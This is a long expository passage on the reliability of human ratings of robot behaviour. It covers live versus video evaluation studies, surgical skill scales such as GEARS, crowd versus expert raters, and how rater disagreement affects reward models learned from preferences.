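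These studies show how feelings change between conditions or groups, not how much two people differ about the same movement. Asking each person to rate the same movement more than once would show how much of that difference is stable, as it did for the raters of robot navigation. An average score can also hide the people who matter most here. If eight out of ten patients rate their comfort at 5 and two rate it at 1, the average is still 4.2, but a hospital would want to know that one patient in five is frightened.

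### What a force limit can settle

Engineers can answer some safety questions by measurement, without relying on anyone's opinion. For example, they can let a robot arm hit a sensor about as stiff as a human hand and measure the force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. The 2016 specification allows a force of up to 140 newtons on a trapped hand and 65 newtons on a face. It allows up to 280 newtons for a brief impact on a hand that is free to move away, so a brief impact of 200 newtons on a free hand is within the limit.

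*RoboGrade* has a different standard, under which any contact that a robot initiates with a person is severe. A gentle tap on the hand would pass the force test, but the robot would still lose two points under *RoboGrade*. This rule suits a rater who has only a video, because the video shows the contact but not the force.

People still had to choose the limits. ISO/TS 15066 also limits pressure, based on an experiment in which 100 healthy adults reported when increasing pressure on different parts of the body began to hurt. The limit for each part is the 75th percentile of their answers, so about three-quarters of the volunteers would already have felt some pain at that pressure. The experiment couldn't determine whether a robot should be allowed to cause pain, how many people a limit should protect, or whether healthy adults are the right group to test. A care home might reasonably want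 a lower limit for residents with fragile skin.

A robot can also hurt someone by means other than force. It could keep every contact below 65 newtons and still scald the person at the table with tea.

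## Watching a video or being there

Most of the agreement figures so far come from people who watched recordings. Someone standing next to the robot might judge the same execution differently. In experiments that compare watching a recording with being there, groups often prefer the same behaviour in both settings, at least when the alternatives are clearly different. But their scores can shift up or down, and individuals often change their answers.

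### Three changes at once

Showing people a video instead of a live robot usually changes three things. The robot is on a screen rather than physically present. People watch instead of taking part, so the robot approaches, guides or serves somebody else. And they see only what the camera recorded, whereas someone in the room can lean over to check whether a cup is fully on the shelf.

Each change can happen without the others. *RoboArena*'s on-site evaluators can watch a physical robot from any angle, but the robot isn't serving or approaching them. Someone who steers an avatar behind a virtual robot takes part, but only on a screen. An experiment that makes all three changes at once can't show which one caused a difference in ratings, and if the ratings don't differ, two effects may have cancelled out.

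### The same people, live and on video

*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) reports one of the first direct comparisons of live and video trials, run at the University of Hertfordshire. Fifteen people each sat in an armchair while a wheeled robot brought them a television remote control from the front, the left or the right. They also watched a video of the robot doing the same for an actor. The video first showed the whole room, then the actor's view from the chair. About half the participants saw the live version first, and everyone filled in a questionnaire after each version.

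| Question | Same answer live and on video | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was the robot's speed right? | 13 of 15 (87%) | 0.75 |
| Which approach did you like least? | 11 of 13 (85%) | 0.41 |
| Which approach did you like most? | 8 of 14 (57%) | 0.24 |
| Was the stopping distance right, from the right? | 80% | – |
| Was it right from the front? | 66% | – |
| Was it right from the left? | 60% | – |

These figures measure how often each person gave the same answer in both versions, not how often people agreed with one another. Woods and colleagues report 58% agreement on the favourite approach in one place and 60% in another, but their counts give 57%. The kappa values also come from their counts. Kappa is much lower for the least-liked approach than for speed because nearly everyone liked the frontal approach least in both versions, while opinions on speed were more evenly divided.

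Woods and colleagues expected people to prefer the frontal approach because the robot would be in full view throughout. They could have learned from the video alone that this was wrong.

It is less clear why six of the 14 people changed their minds about the best approach. Four of them switched between left and right, and Woods and colleagues suggest that people had no strong preference between those two. Someone without a strong preference might also switch between two live showings. The robot repeated each approach within each version, but people answered the questions only at the end. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often they would change their answers without a change of medium, so it can't show how much of the switching the video caused.

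The Hertfordshire team then ran a larger trial with 42 people, which Walters, Lohse and colleagues summarise in *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*. The robot approached people who were sitting in the open, sitting at a table, standing in the open or standing with their back to a wall. Each person tried two of these situations, each both live and on video. In both versions, people strongly disliked the robot coming straight at them when they were sitting down or had a wall behind them, and preferred it to come from the front left or front right. People standing in the open found a frontal approach acceptable.

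The comfort scores were also similar. People with their backs to the wall gave the frontal approach an average of 3.33 out of 5 live and 3.62 on video, while the two diagonal approaches averaged between 4.05 and 4.29 in both versions. People at the table instead gave their lowest scores to approaches from behind, both live and on video.

This is good evidence that designers can use video to learn which approaches to avoid. The task suits video because the robot did much the same thing however the person reacted. Walters and colleagues expect video to work less well when the person and the robot have to respond to each other.

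### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

Woods and colleagues tested whether people's favourite approach differed between the live and video versions, and found no significant difference. These are the answers of the 14 people who named a favourite in both:

| Favourite live | Front on video | Left on video | Right on video | Total live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
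| Left | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total on video | 1 | 6 | 7 | 14 |

Six people changed their answer, but the totals are the same in both versions. Woods and colleagues used the McNemar–Bowker test, which compares the number of people who switched in each direction between two answers, such as from left to right and from right to left. Two people switched in each of those directions, and one person switched each way between front and left, so every difference is zero. The test would have shown no difference even if all 14 people had switched, as long as the switches balanced.

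A designer choosing one approach for every household would pick the right-hand one from either the video or the live answers. But a robot that used the video to learn each person's favourite would choose wrongly for six of the 14 people, judging by their live answers.

A small study can miss a real difference between averages. For the approach from the right, people seemed slightly more comfortable live than on video, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.14). With 15 people, that result is compatible with anything from a small difference in favour of video to a large one in favour of live (about −0.15 to 0.96 standard deviations of people's individual changes).

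To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that all the plausible differences are smaller. Suppose that half a point on a five-point scale is the smallest difference that matters. Suppose also that the average difference is 0.2 and that individual differences have a standard deviation of 1.2:

| People | Average difference | Plausible range (95%) | Significant difference? | Equivalent within half a point? |
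|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 | −0.46 to 0.86 | No | Not shown |
| 150 | 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.39 | Yes | Yes |

Only the large study finds a significant difference, and that difference is too small to matter. The small study could still have missed a difference large enough to matter.

*Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) had people do assembly work with a robot, either in a laboratory or in a simulation seen through a static camera. The researchers found no significant differences in workload or in how much the robot disturbed people, and concluded that the simulation preserved all the key aspects of the work. But the average score for feeling disrupted was 2.5 in the laboratory and 2.0 in the simulation, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The difference also came close to significance for the statement "The way the robot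 moved made me uncomfortable." The study therefore doesn't prove that the simulation can replace the laboratory for measuring discomfort.

### A robot that needs someone to open a door

Researchers often compromise by comparing several behaviours on video, then repeating the most promising comparison live. Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) did this in *VID2REAL HRI* with a four-legged robot that needed a passer-by to press a button and open a door. They filmed the videos from the passer-by's point of view, at the door where they later ran the live study. Online, 385 people watched all four behaviours and rated the robot's social intelligence on eight five-point scales. Another 26 people then met the robot in person, 13 for each of two behaviours.

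| What the robot did | Average online | Average live |
|---|---|---|
| Waited silently | 3.15 | 3.43 |
| Turned its head to the person, then the door | 3.60 | – |
| Asked aloud for help | 3.61 | – |
| Turned its head and asked | 3.83 | 3.95 |

The robot that turned and asked scored higher both online (by 0.68) and live (by 0.52). The live study had so few people that the true gap there could plausibly be anything from about zero to 1.05. The replication therefore supports the direction of the online result but is too imprecise to confirm its size.

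People's behavior is firmer evidence. Eleven of the 13 people opened the door when the robot turned and asked, but only one of 13 did when it waited silently. The samples are small, but the plausible ranges for the two rates (58% to 96% and 1% to 33%) don't overlap.

Online viewers' ratings put the two robots in the right order, but may have overstated how willing they would be to help. Hauser and colleagues measured willingness by asking how well the person in the video represented what the viewer would have done. The average was 4.38 out of 5 for the robot that turned and asked, and 3.37 for the silent one. The second score may mean that viewers leaned slightly towards helping the silent robot, but hardly anyone who met it in person did so. People may realise more easily that a robot needs help when they watch a video of it than when they walk past it. The two groups also differed in age,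 averaging 39 online and 21 live.

The live study compared only the two behaviours that differed most online. Hauser and colleagues calculated that it would take 6,902 people to detect a difference between the robot that only turned its head and the one that only asked. Their live results therefore don't show whether video preserves small differences.

The live study had too few people even for the easy comparison. Hauser and colleagues calculated that 22 people would give a 95% chance of detecting the difference. But they appear to have based this on how much each online viewer's ratings changed between behaviours, which doesn't depend on how generous that viewer is overall. The live study compared ratings from different people, whose generosity varies. The spread of scores between online viewers suggests that it needed about 60 people, and that its 26 gave it closer to a 60% chance than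 a 95% one.

### When being there changes the answer

*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people interacted with a robot either in the same room or over live video. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues (2010) had people move books, and found that they kept further away from the robot and were more likely to carry out an unusual request from it when it was physically present. Nicole Salomons and colleagues (2022) had people exercise, and found that they made fewer mistakes when the robot was in the room.

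Those are measures of behaviour, and the evidence on people's opinions is mixed. Jamy Li's 2015 review suggests that people may see a robot more positively when it is physically present. People also empathise more with a physical robot than a simulated one, according to Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?* But *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2019) tested whether people understood a robot's directions when it was virtual, remote or in the room, and found similar results in all but one set of conditions. People's comments about the robots were also largely the same.

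Some effects can also appear on a screen but not in person. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), the way researchers framed a robot and the robot's behavior both influenced how much people thought it had a mind, but only in virtual settings. Because results vary this much, it makes sense to consider what the robot was doing in each experiment. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) does so by classifying the robots' tasks and social roles in a review of 65 studies.

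Tsoi and colleagues' own experiment shows how much the task can matter. They divided 160 people into four groups of 40. One group met a wheeled robot in a laboratory, and another met a simulated copy of it in a web browser. The other two groups watched recordings of those encounters from the participants' point of view. In one task, the robot led the person along a set route around obstacles. In the other, it led them to a picture, asked them to count objects in it, moved away while they counted, and then came back towards them.

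People who watched videos of the physical robot leading the way rated it as more competent than did people who had followed it (5.05 against 4.65 out of 7). In the picture task, people who took part, in the laboratory or the simulation, gave higher ratings than those who watched videos (5.56 against 5.20). Perhaps followers noticed hesitations because they had to match the robot's pace. In the picture task, the robot moved away and returned, which may have seemed more considerate to the person it was making room for.

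Both differences are small, and the first could be a coincidence, since its p-value was 0.05 and Tsoi and colleagues made around 40 such comparisons. But in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people who watched videos of a simulated robot leading the way also rated it more competent than people who followed it did. The people who met the physical robot had responded to flyers or word of mouth, while everyone else took part online, so some of the difference between the laboratory and the other conditions may come from who took part.

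### Guessing what the follower thought

*Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues, 2023) compares people who took part in a robot encounter to people who only observed it. The encounter took place in virtual reality, so the robot was simulated for both groups. For the data collection, called SEAN Together, sixty people wore headsets and followed the robot through a virtual warehouse. It usually headed for its destination, but sometimes spun on the spot or went the wrong way. The simulation paused occasionally so they could rate, from 1 to 5, how competent the robot was, how surprising its behaviour was and how clear its intentions were.

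Zhang and colleagues then asked 100 people online to guess those ratings for 120 eight-second extracts and paid them a small bonus for each correct guess. The observers saw a moving plan of the warehouse, an animated copy of the follower's face, or both. The plan showed the robot, the follower, nearby pedestrians, obstacles and the destination. Ten observers judged each extract in each format.

| What the follower rated | Exact matches, face only | Exact matches, plan only | Exact matches, both | Average error, both |
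|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 19% | 40% | 42% | 0.99 points |
| Surprise | 20% | 30% | 32% | 1.12 points |
| Clear intentions | 21% | 37% | 41% | 1.07 points |

Random guesses would be right about 20% of the time, so the face alone didn't help observers guess the exact rating. The plan helped a lot, but even with both the face and the plan, observers were wrong more than half the time. They did better when Zhang and colleagues reduced the ratings to two levels, which for competence meant 1 or 2 versus 3 to 5. Their F1 scores were then between 0.64 and 0.69, on a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases and equals 1 for perfect guesses.

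The observers were guessing the followers' opinions of the robot, so these errors don't measure how far the two groups disagreed about it. Even an excellent observer might not know that a particular follower rarely gives a 5. Some of the errors were avoidable, though. A computer program with the same information predicted the exact competence rating 52% of the time, after learning from over 2,000 other rated extracts, including some from the same followers.

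More recently, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, also asked 80 people online to guess, from top-down SEAN Together videos, how competent the follower had found the robot. The half who saw ten executions that followers had rated 1 to 3 guessed 1.96 on average. The half who saw ten that followers had rated 4 or 5 guessed 2.69 on average, at least 1.3 points below the followers' own average rating.

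Diehl and colleagues drew the second set from cases where their model had wrongly predicted a low rating, based on how the robot moved in relation to its destination. Viewers had much the same information, so they were likely to make the same mistake. The gap would probably be smaller for a random selection of executions that followers had liked.

Viewers could also see the destination on the plan, whereas the followers didn't know in advance where the robot was taking them. A robot that moved steadily in the wrong direction could therefore seem competent to a follower but not to a viewer. The view from above is better for judging whether the robot navigated well, but only the follower can report what it was like to follow it.

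Diehl and colleagues also used their model to design better movements for the same situations. Viewers' average ratings rose from 1.96 to 3.59 in the first set and from 2.69 to 3.42 in the second. But no follower experienced the new movements, and the videos kept the follower's original path, so the robot sometimes pulled away from the person it was guiding. The improvement may be different for people who actually follow the robot.

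### What a camera removes and what it adds

A video can leave out things a rater needs to know. Distance along the line of sight is hard to judge from a single camera, so a cup can appear safely on a shelf when part of its base is over the edge. The videos in Tsoi and colleagues' experiment had no sound, and without it a rater can't hear a motor straining or a glass cracking. A rater also can't see how hard a gripper is squeezing. These gaps may make raters too lenient without making them disagree.

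Video also removes the physical risk, which matters most for perceived safety. Viewers don't have to wonder whether a swinging robot arm will stop, so they might be expected to report less discomfort. In Tsoi and colleagues' picture task, discomfort averaged 1.71 out of 7 for people who watched the physical robot on video and 2.06 for those who met it, although the difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06). Simulation may have the opposite effect, since Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that virtual robots can cause more discomfort than real ones. Researchers therefore can't predict how people would feel in person by adding a fixed amount to ratings from a screen.

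But a recording lets people look again. *SIGVerse* (2020) describes a system that records people's encounters with robots in virtual reality. Judges who weren't involved can then rewind an encounter, replay the important moments and change their viewpoint, much as video referees do in football. They aren't limited to a fixed camera, but they still aren't taking part.

Slower playback gives raters more time to look at each frame, but it doesn't show what happened between frames, so it helps less when the frame rate is low. At 30 frames per second, a gripper moving at one metre per second travels more than 3 cm between frames, so the camera can miss a brief contact.

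Replaying a video can also change the standard a rater applies. A rater who replays a grasp five times may mark it down for a wobble that nobody in the room noticed. That is helpful if the wobble shows that the grip is about to fail, but misleading if the aim is to find out whether the person receiving the object would mind.

Camera angle can also influence raters. In their guidelines for such videos, Walters and colleagues call for an opening shot of the whole scene, then mostly the user's point of view, in real time and without quick cuts. They rule out the robot's point of view so that viewers empathise with the person. This suits studies of how a user might feel, but a close view of the table would be better for checking whether a gripper dropped a ring.

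A recording lets any number of people judge exactly the same execution, which is its main advantage for measuring agreement. Live executions vary. For example, the robot in the Hertfordshire pilot was meant to stop half a metre from the person but could stop up to 15 cm too near or too far, and Hauser and colleagues' robot sometimes missed the right moment to turn its head. Two people who each meet a robot may therefore disagree because it behaved differently for each of them. Walters and colleagues avoided this by showing recordings to 233 people in Germany, Britain and Sweden.

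Researchers could combine the advantages of both by recording a live execution and collecting ratings from the person taking part, a bystander, someone watching a live feed and someone with replay and several camera angles. They would all judge the same event, so comparing their ratings would help separate the effects of participation, physical presence and viewpoint. Surgery suits part of this comparison because assessors can score an operation live or from a recording.

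## What ratings of robot-assisted surgery show

Surgeons have scored one another's work with robotic instruments for well over a decade, often from video. They use scales with written criteria, dozens of studies have measured how well raters agree, and the scores can be checked against patients' records. In these studies a surgeon steers the instruments from a console, so a low score is a judgment of the surgeon's work with the robot, not of a robot's policy. The evidence is still useful because the raters, like people who grade robot videos, watch instruments handle objects and decide how well it went.

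### GEARS and OSATS

The most widely studied scale is the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS). Goh, Goldfarb and colleagues developed it with expert surgeons by breaking robotic operations into their basic elements (*Global evaluative assessment of robotic skills*, 2012). It has six items, each scored from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30.

| Item | Lowest score | Highest score |
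|---|---|---|
| Depth perception | Keeps overshooting the target | Goes straight to it |
| Bimanual dexterity | Relies on one hand | Uses both hands together |
| Efficiency | Makes many uncertain movements and little progress | Progresses steadily and confidently |
| Force sensitivity | Tears tissue or breaks sutures | Applies the right tension and does almost no damage |
| Autonomy | Can't finish even with guidance | Finishes without prompting |
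| Robotic control | Has a poor camera view and lets instruments collide | Keeps a good view with few collisions |

Most GEARS items have a counterpart in a household robot's execution quality, but autonomy here means how much coaching the surgeon needs. A silent video may not show that, and several video studies leave the item out, which makes the maximum score 25. Other researchers leave out depth perception instead. According to *Simulation Training in Video-Assisted and Robotic-Assisted Cardiac Surgery*, depth perception doesn't distinguish trainees from consultants, perhaps because the console's 3D view helps trainees. Two studies can therefore both report "modified GEARS" scores out of 25 that are based on different sets of items.

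GEARS has a forerunner, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), which researchers also use for surgery without robots. OSATS items include respect for tissue, time and motion, instrument handling, the flow of the operation and the use of assistants.

### How far surgeons agree

Goh and colleagues tested GEARS on 25 trainees and four senior surgeons during prostate operations. The senior surgeon in charge, a trained observer and the person operating all filled in the scale, and the ICC for the total score was 0.80. If 0.80 is the ICC for the average of the three raters' scores, a single rater's ICC would be about 0.57. The group also ranged from trainees to experts, which makes a high ICC easier to reach.

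The broadest review is *Evaluation of objective tools and artificial intelligence in robotic surgery technical skills* (Boal, Anastasiou and colleagues, 2023). It found 58 studies that used GEARS, of which 21 reported excellent reliability and three reported low or poor reliability. These results are hard to compare because the studies used different statistics, and "excellent" could describe either one rater or an average of several.

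Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery*, studied 42 surgeons who had just finished a seven-day robotic course and were operating on pigs. Seven experts scored each video. Each expert had performed more than 500 robotic operations, didn't know who was operating, and could pause and replay the video. The ICC for the *average* of the seven was 0.60, 0.71 and 0.64 in three batches of videos. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the ICC for a single expert would be only 0.18 to 0.26.

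These estimates are imprecise (the plausible range for the first batch's average is 0.25 to 0.84). The 42 surgeons had also all taken the same course, so they may have been about equally good. But people who use GEARS to grade a class of trainees are also comparing surgeons who took the same course, and they would learn little about who was best from one expert's score.

### Counting errors instead

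Many surgical researchers think raters would agree more if they ticked off specific errors. Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues tested this with two pairs of raters in *Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum*, a trial at 12 training centres. After practising on five videos and discussing their scores, the raters watched 99 people carry out tasks such as knot tying and cutting on bird tissue, and completed both GEARS and a 32-item checklist for each person. Average raw agreement was 82% to 97% on the checklist, compared with 40% to 67% on GEARS.

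Part of the gap comes from measuring agreement as a percentage. If two raters each mark an error on one checklist item in ten, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. If they use three of the five GEARS scores equally often, they would agree only a third of the time by chance, so 55% agreement gives a kappa of 0.33. GEARS scores that nearly match also count as full disagreements. The checklist may well be more reliable, but probably by less than the percentages suggest.

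Other studies of real robotic operations report similarly low agreement on GEARS scores. *Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* reports average agreement of 0.49 for rectal surgery. *Objective assessment of intraoperative skills for robot-assisted partial nephrectomy (RAPN)* reports an average of 0.44 for kidney surgery, with a range of 0 to 0.8. If these figures are also shares of matching scores, the same caution applies.

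### Where raters agree least

Studies seldom publish agreement for each GEARS item, so the best evidence on which judgements are hardest comes from other scales. In *Learning by doing*, assessors looked for seven kinds of problem in 70 videos of gallbladder surgery without a robot. The ICC was 0.94 for perforating the gallbladder, 0.59 for lack of progress and 0.52 for cutting in the wrong plane. Agreement on the other four was not significant, possibly because some of those errors were rare.

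Assessors can see a perforation, just as they can see a robot drop a ring. They need an idea of how fast the operation should be going to notice a lack of progress, and they need to know where the right plane is to notice the wrong one. This fits the evidence that people agree well on whether something happened when a robot did a task, but less well on how efficiently the robot worked.

Agreement also varies by task. In *Shortening surgical training through robotics*, two trained assessors scored robotic and conventional keyhole surgery on human cadavers. Their ICC was 0.78 for part of a gallbladder removal and 0.97 to 0.99 for suturing. Assessors may agree more on suturing because they can inspect the finished stitches. But medical students did some of the suturing alongside surgical trainees, which probably widened the range of skill and so raised the ICC. Some aspects of suturing are also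 harder to judge than others, with ICCs ranging from 0.51 to 0.97 in *An Assessment Tool to Provide Targeted Feedback to Robotic Surgical Trainees* (2022).

Some of the disagreement is simply harshness. *Simulation-based assessment of robotic cardiac surgery skills* breaks down the variation in scores for three heart-surgery tasks:

| Task | Due to differences between participants | Due to some raters being harsher |
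|---|---|---|
| Closing the atrium | 47% | 21% |
| Placing stitches in the mitral valve | 27% | 34% |
| Freeing an artery from the chest wall | 4% | 33% |

On the artery task, scores depended far more on the rater than on the participant. The choice of rater could therefore decide who passes an exam, even if the ranking of participants stays the same.

### Crowds against surgeons

Ratings from expert surgeons are expensive and slow to get, so researchers have tried asking the public. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) recruited 149 volunteers through a Danish patients' association. The 45 five-minute videos showed 15 surgeons each doing three parts of a prostate operation on a simulator. Five of the surgeons were novices, five had done other robotic operations and five were experienced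 in this one. Each volunteer read an explanation of the scale and rated ten videos. Two experienced surgeons, who had practised together first, rated all of them. None of the raters knew who was operating.

Inter-rater reliability was 0.29 for the volunteers and 0.61 for the surgeons, one of whom tended to score several points lower than the other. The surgeons' scores separated the novices from the most experienced group, while the volunteers' scores did so for only one of the three parts. This comparison somewhat favours the surgeons, because Olsen and colleagues combined the three parts for the surgeons but tested each part separately for the volunteers.

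After each video, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the experienced surgeons' videos.

Earlier studies found that crowds did much better. Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills*, had 50 crowd workers and seven surgeons score each of 12 bladder repairs on pigs. The correlation between the two groups' scores was 0.95, and the crowd finished in under five hours while the surgeons took 14 days. Averaging helps explain this, because the average of 50 workers' scores would have a reliability of 0.95 even if one worker's reliability were only 0.29. But Olsen and colleagues also had about 33 ratings per video, so the number of raters doesn't explain why their volunteers did so badly. They suggest that earlier studies used simpler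 tasks and compared people whose skills differed more.

Crowds may also rank surgeons well without using the scale as experts do. In *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016), 25 surgeons and 680 crowd workers rated clips of real prostate operations by 12 practising surgeons. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.78, and the groups consistently agreed on the order of the lower-scoring surgeons. But the surgeon raters' scores ranged from 15.8 to 21.7, and the crowd's only from 19.2 to 20.9. With a pass mark of 19, all 12 would pass on the crowd's scores, but at least one would fail on the surgeon raters' scores. *Evaluating the evaluators* found an even narrower range of scores from a commercial crowd-scoring service, with a standard deviation below 0.5. The service's scores didn't distinguish novices from experts in either of two common operations.

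### Does training raters help?

There is little direct evidence that training raters reduces disagreement. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial in which 44 surgeons took either a short or a more immersive course on applying a shared standard to performance in the operating room. Their scores matched an expert consensus 80% of the time after the short course and 88% after the longer one, but the difference wasn't significant. Since both groups had some training, the trial couldn't show whether training is better than none.

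A smaller trial by Rogers and colleagues, covered in the same review, did have an untrained group. Eight surgeons scored a video of somebody tying a knot, and some of them first watched a video about common rating errors. Reliability was 0.71 with training and 0.80 without. Knot tying is simple enough that there was little room for improvement, and according to the review, warning people about errors isn't the most effective kind of training.

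Training also doesn't guarantee agreement. After practising together, Satava and colleagues' raters still gave different GEARS scores on a third to more than half of the items. The two surgeons in Olsen and colleagues' study discussed practice videos until they agreed, but one was still consistently harsher. Boal and colleagues nevertheless think expert, trained raters and regular checks would probably improve reliability. The checks may matter most, since they would reveal when raters are starting to score differently.

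### Scoring live and on video

A recording should lose less information in robotic surgery than in a kitchen, because the surgeon also works from a camera image. Good comparisons of live and recorded ratings are scarce, and the closest one involves no robot. In *A novel simulator-based checklist for evaluating residents' competence in cerebral angiography*, assessors used a checklist to score trainees practising a procedure for imaging the brain's blood vessels. Scores from screen recordings matched the live ones, although the recordings missed the preparation beforehand. Three trainees' scores did not improve under live observation, apparently because of nerves. If so, an assessor in the room can change a trainee's performance as well as the judgement of it, though nerves wouldn't affect a robot's policy.

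*Learning by doing* compared surgeons' ratings of how difficult their own operations were with ratings by people who watched the video. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately well (ICC 0.68), but they measured the difficulty of the case, not the surgeon's skill.

In *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, one trainer used a 69-item checklist to score people live as they set up a surgical robot, and two others scored 12 recordings of the same sessions. If the live trainer differed from the other two more than they differed from each other, video might be the reason. But because only one trainer scored live, that person's harshness could also explain the difference.

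### Do the scores predict what happens to patients?

Even perfect agreement among raters would not show that their scores relate to patients' outcomes. *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) combined seven studies, covering nearly 18,000 operations, in which people had scored surgeons from video. Patients of the top quarter of surgeons had 56% lower odds of needing another operation than patients of the bottom quarter. Higher-scoring surgeons also had lower complication rates, but rates of death, leaks and infection did not differ significantly.

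These studies are good evidence that raters can see real differences in how well surgery is performed, but the evidence is weaker for robotic surgery. Only two of the seven studies involved robots, and one of those followed 46 patients of a single surgeon. The studies also can't rule out that highly rated surgeons work in better hospitals or treat healthier patients.

A newer study, *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026), found no such link in 164 complex robotic operations on organs such as the stomach, liver and pancreas. At least two trained experts had scored each operation, and their GEARS scores didn't predict complications. Longer operations did have more complications.

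The scores could still be meaningful, for three reasons. They hardly varied, with an average of 19.9 out of 25 and a standard deviation of 0.86. Only about 20 patients had a serious complication, so the result is compatible with each extra point cutting the odds of one by 19% or raising them by 84%. The analysis also held the length of the operation constant, which would hide some of the benefit of skill if skilled surgeons avoid complications partly by finishing sooner.

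Surgical robots also record their own movements, which allows a check that doesn't depend on raters. *Association between objective performance indicators and patient outcomes in robotic surgery* (2025) reviews nine studies in which measurements from such recordings were associated with outcomes including blood loss and recovery of continence. So some aspects of how the instruments move matter to patients, even if two experts score the same video differently.

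### What carries over to autonomous robots

The crowd results suggest that crowd workers may put two robots in the right order but give both nearly the same score. A quality threshold that engineers chose from their own ratings could then accept or reject almost every robot video. But crowds should be better at judging household robots than at judging surgeons, at least when the mistakes are visible, because most people have done chores like putting away dishes and hardly anyone has performed surgery.

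The surgeons agree partly because they share a professional standard. When they use GEARS to rate whether someone applied the right tension, they can draw on years of training about how tissue behaves. There is no comparable training in how fast a robot should clear a table or how gently it should put down a cup. Engineers might develop a standard, but the people who live with the robot may not share it. Even with a professional standard, a single expert's ratings weren't reliable in Xiao and colleagues' study.

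A robotics laboratory can run the same policy 100 times from similar starting positions to see how often it fails, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation this way because every patient is different. The laboratory could ask people to rate a few successful executions by each of several policies, then test whether the policies with low ratings drop or break more things in later runs. This would show whether the hesitations and wobbles that raters mark down predict failure or only look bad.

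## What disagreement does to a reward learned from preferences

When preference labels are used to train a robot, and not only to rank its policies, disagreement between raters affects how the robot moves. If raters disagree because they sometimes make mistakes, more labels largely solve the problem. If they want different things, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the split, and the trained robot will leave some of them dissatisfied. Both causes can produce the same agreement figure, so researchers need to collect labels in a way that distinguishes the two.

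### From choices to behaviour

A common way to learn from these labels is *preference-based reinforcement learning*. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, describe it as a loop:

1. The robot, often a simulated one, tries out movements, which are close to random at first.
2. A program selects pairs of short recordings, and people choose the better one in each pair.
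3. A reward model learns to score every moment of a recording so that the preferred recording gets the higher total. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, with these totals as the scores.
4. The policy practises and adjusts its movements to earn more reward. Its new movements supply the next pairs.

The program often trains several reward models at once and selects the pairs on which their predictions differ most, because labels for those pairs improve the models most. People may also find these pairs hard to compare, and so agree on them less than on randomly chosen pairs.

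Training a policy on the learned reward can also turn a slight preference into consistent behaviour. If the reward model scores quick movements a little above careful ones, a policy that only maximises reward will move quickly every time, even if 40% of raters preferred the careful movement.

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used preferences to train a physical humanoid robot. One expert compared 100 pairs of executions, shown side by side from three viewpoints, and favoured those that did the task better with cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts. For each execution, an AI model proposed 12 sequences of scores. Chen and colleagues kept one sequence per execution, so that the total scores matched as many of the expert's choices as possible, and trained a reward model on the sequences they kept. The reward model then graded short segments of the robot's later attempts,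 and the policy learned which segments to imitate.

After two rounds of practice, the success rate rose from 93% to 100% for packing an object in a box, from 70% to 98% for inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% for passing a plate between the robot's hands. A hundred labels can be enough to help. But success rates don't show whether the reward model learned the expert's preferences for grasps and smoothness, and a second expert might have chosen differently.

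This method is also unlikely to catch the expert's mistakes. The 100 pairs contained about 200 executions, so most executions appeared in only one pair. Unless the AI model's proposed scores for the two executions were far apart, some combination would fit the expert's choice even if it was a mistake.

### When raters slip

Navasardyan and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 88% of pairs. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each annotator has the same chance p of finding it on every pair, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

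p² + (1 − p)² = 0.88

This gives p = 0.936, so each annotator is right about 94% of the time. A majority of three such raters is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.988

or about 99% of the time. But 88% agreement can also arise in other ways, in which a majority vote helps much less:

| Why raters disagree on 12% of pairs | One rater is right | A majority of three is right |
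|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, equally likely on every pair | 94% | 99% |
| Everyone is wrong on 5% of pairs, with independent slips on the rest | 89% | 94% |
| Everyone guesses on 24% of pairs and is right on the rest | 88% | 88% |

A majority vote can't correct errors that all raters share. If everyone is wrong on the same 5% of pairs, adding raters can't raise the vote's accuracy above 95%. When no rater can see a difference, the majority of three votes is no more accurate than one rater's guess.

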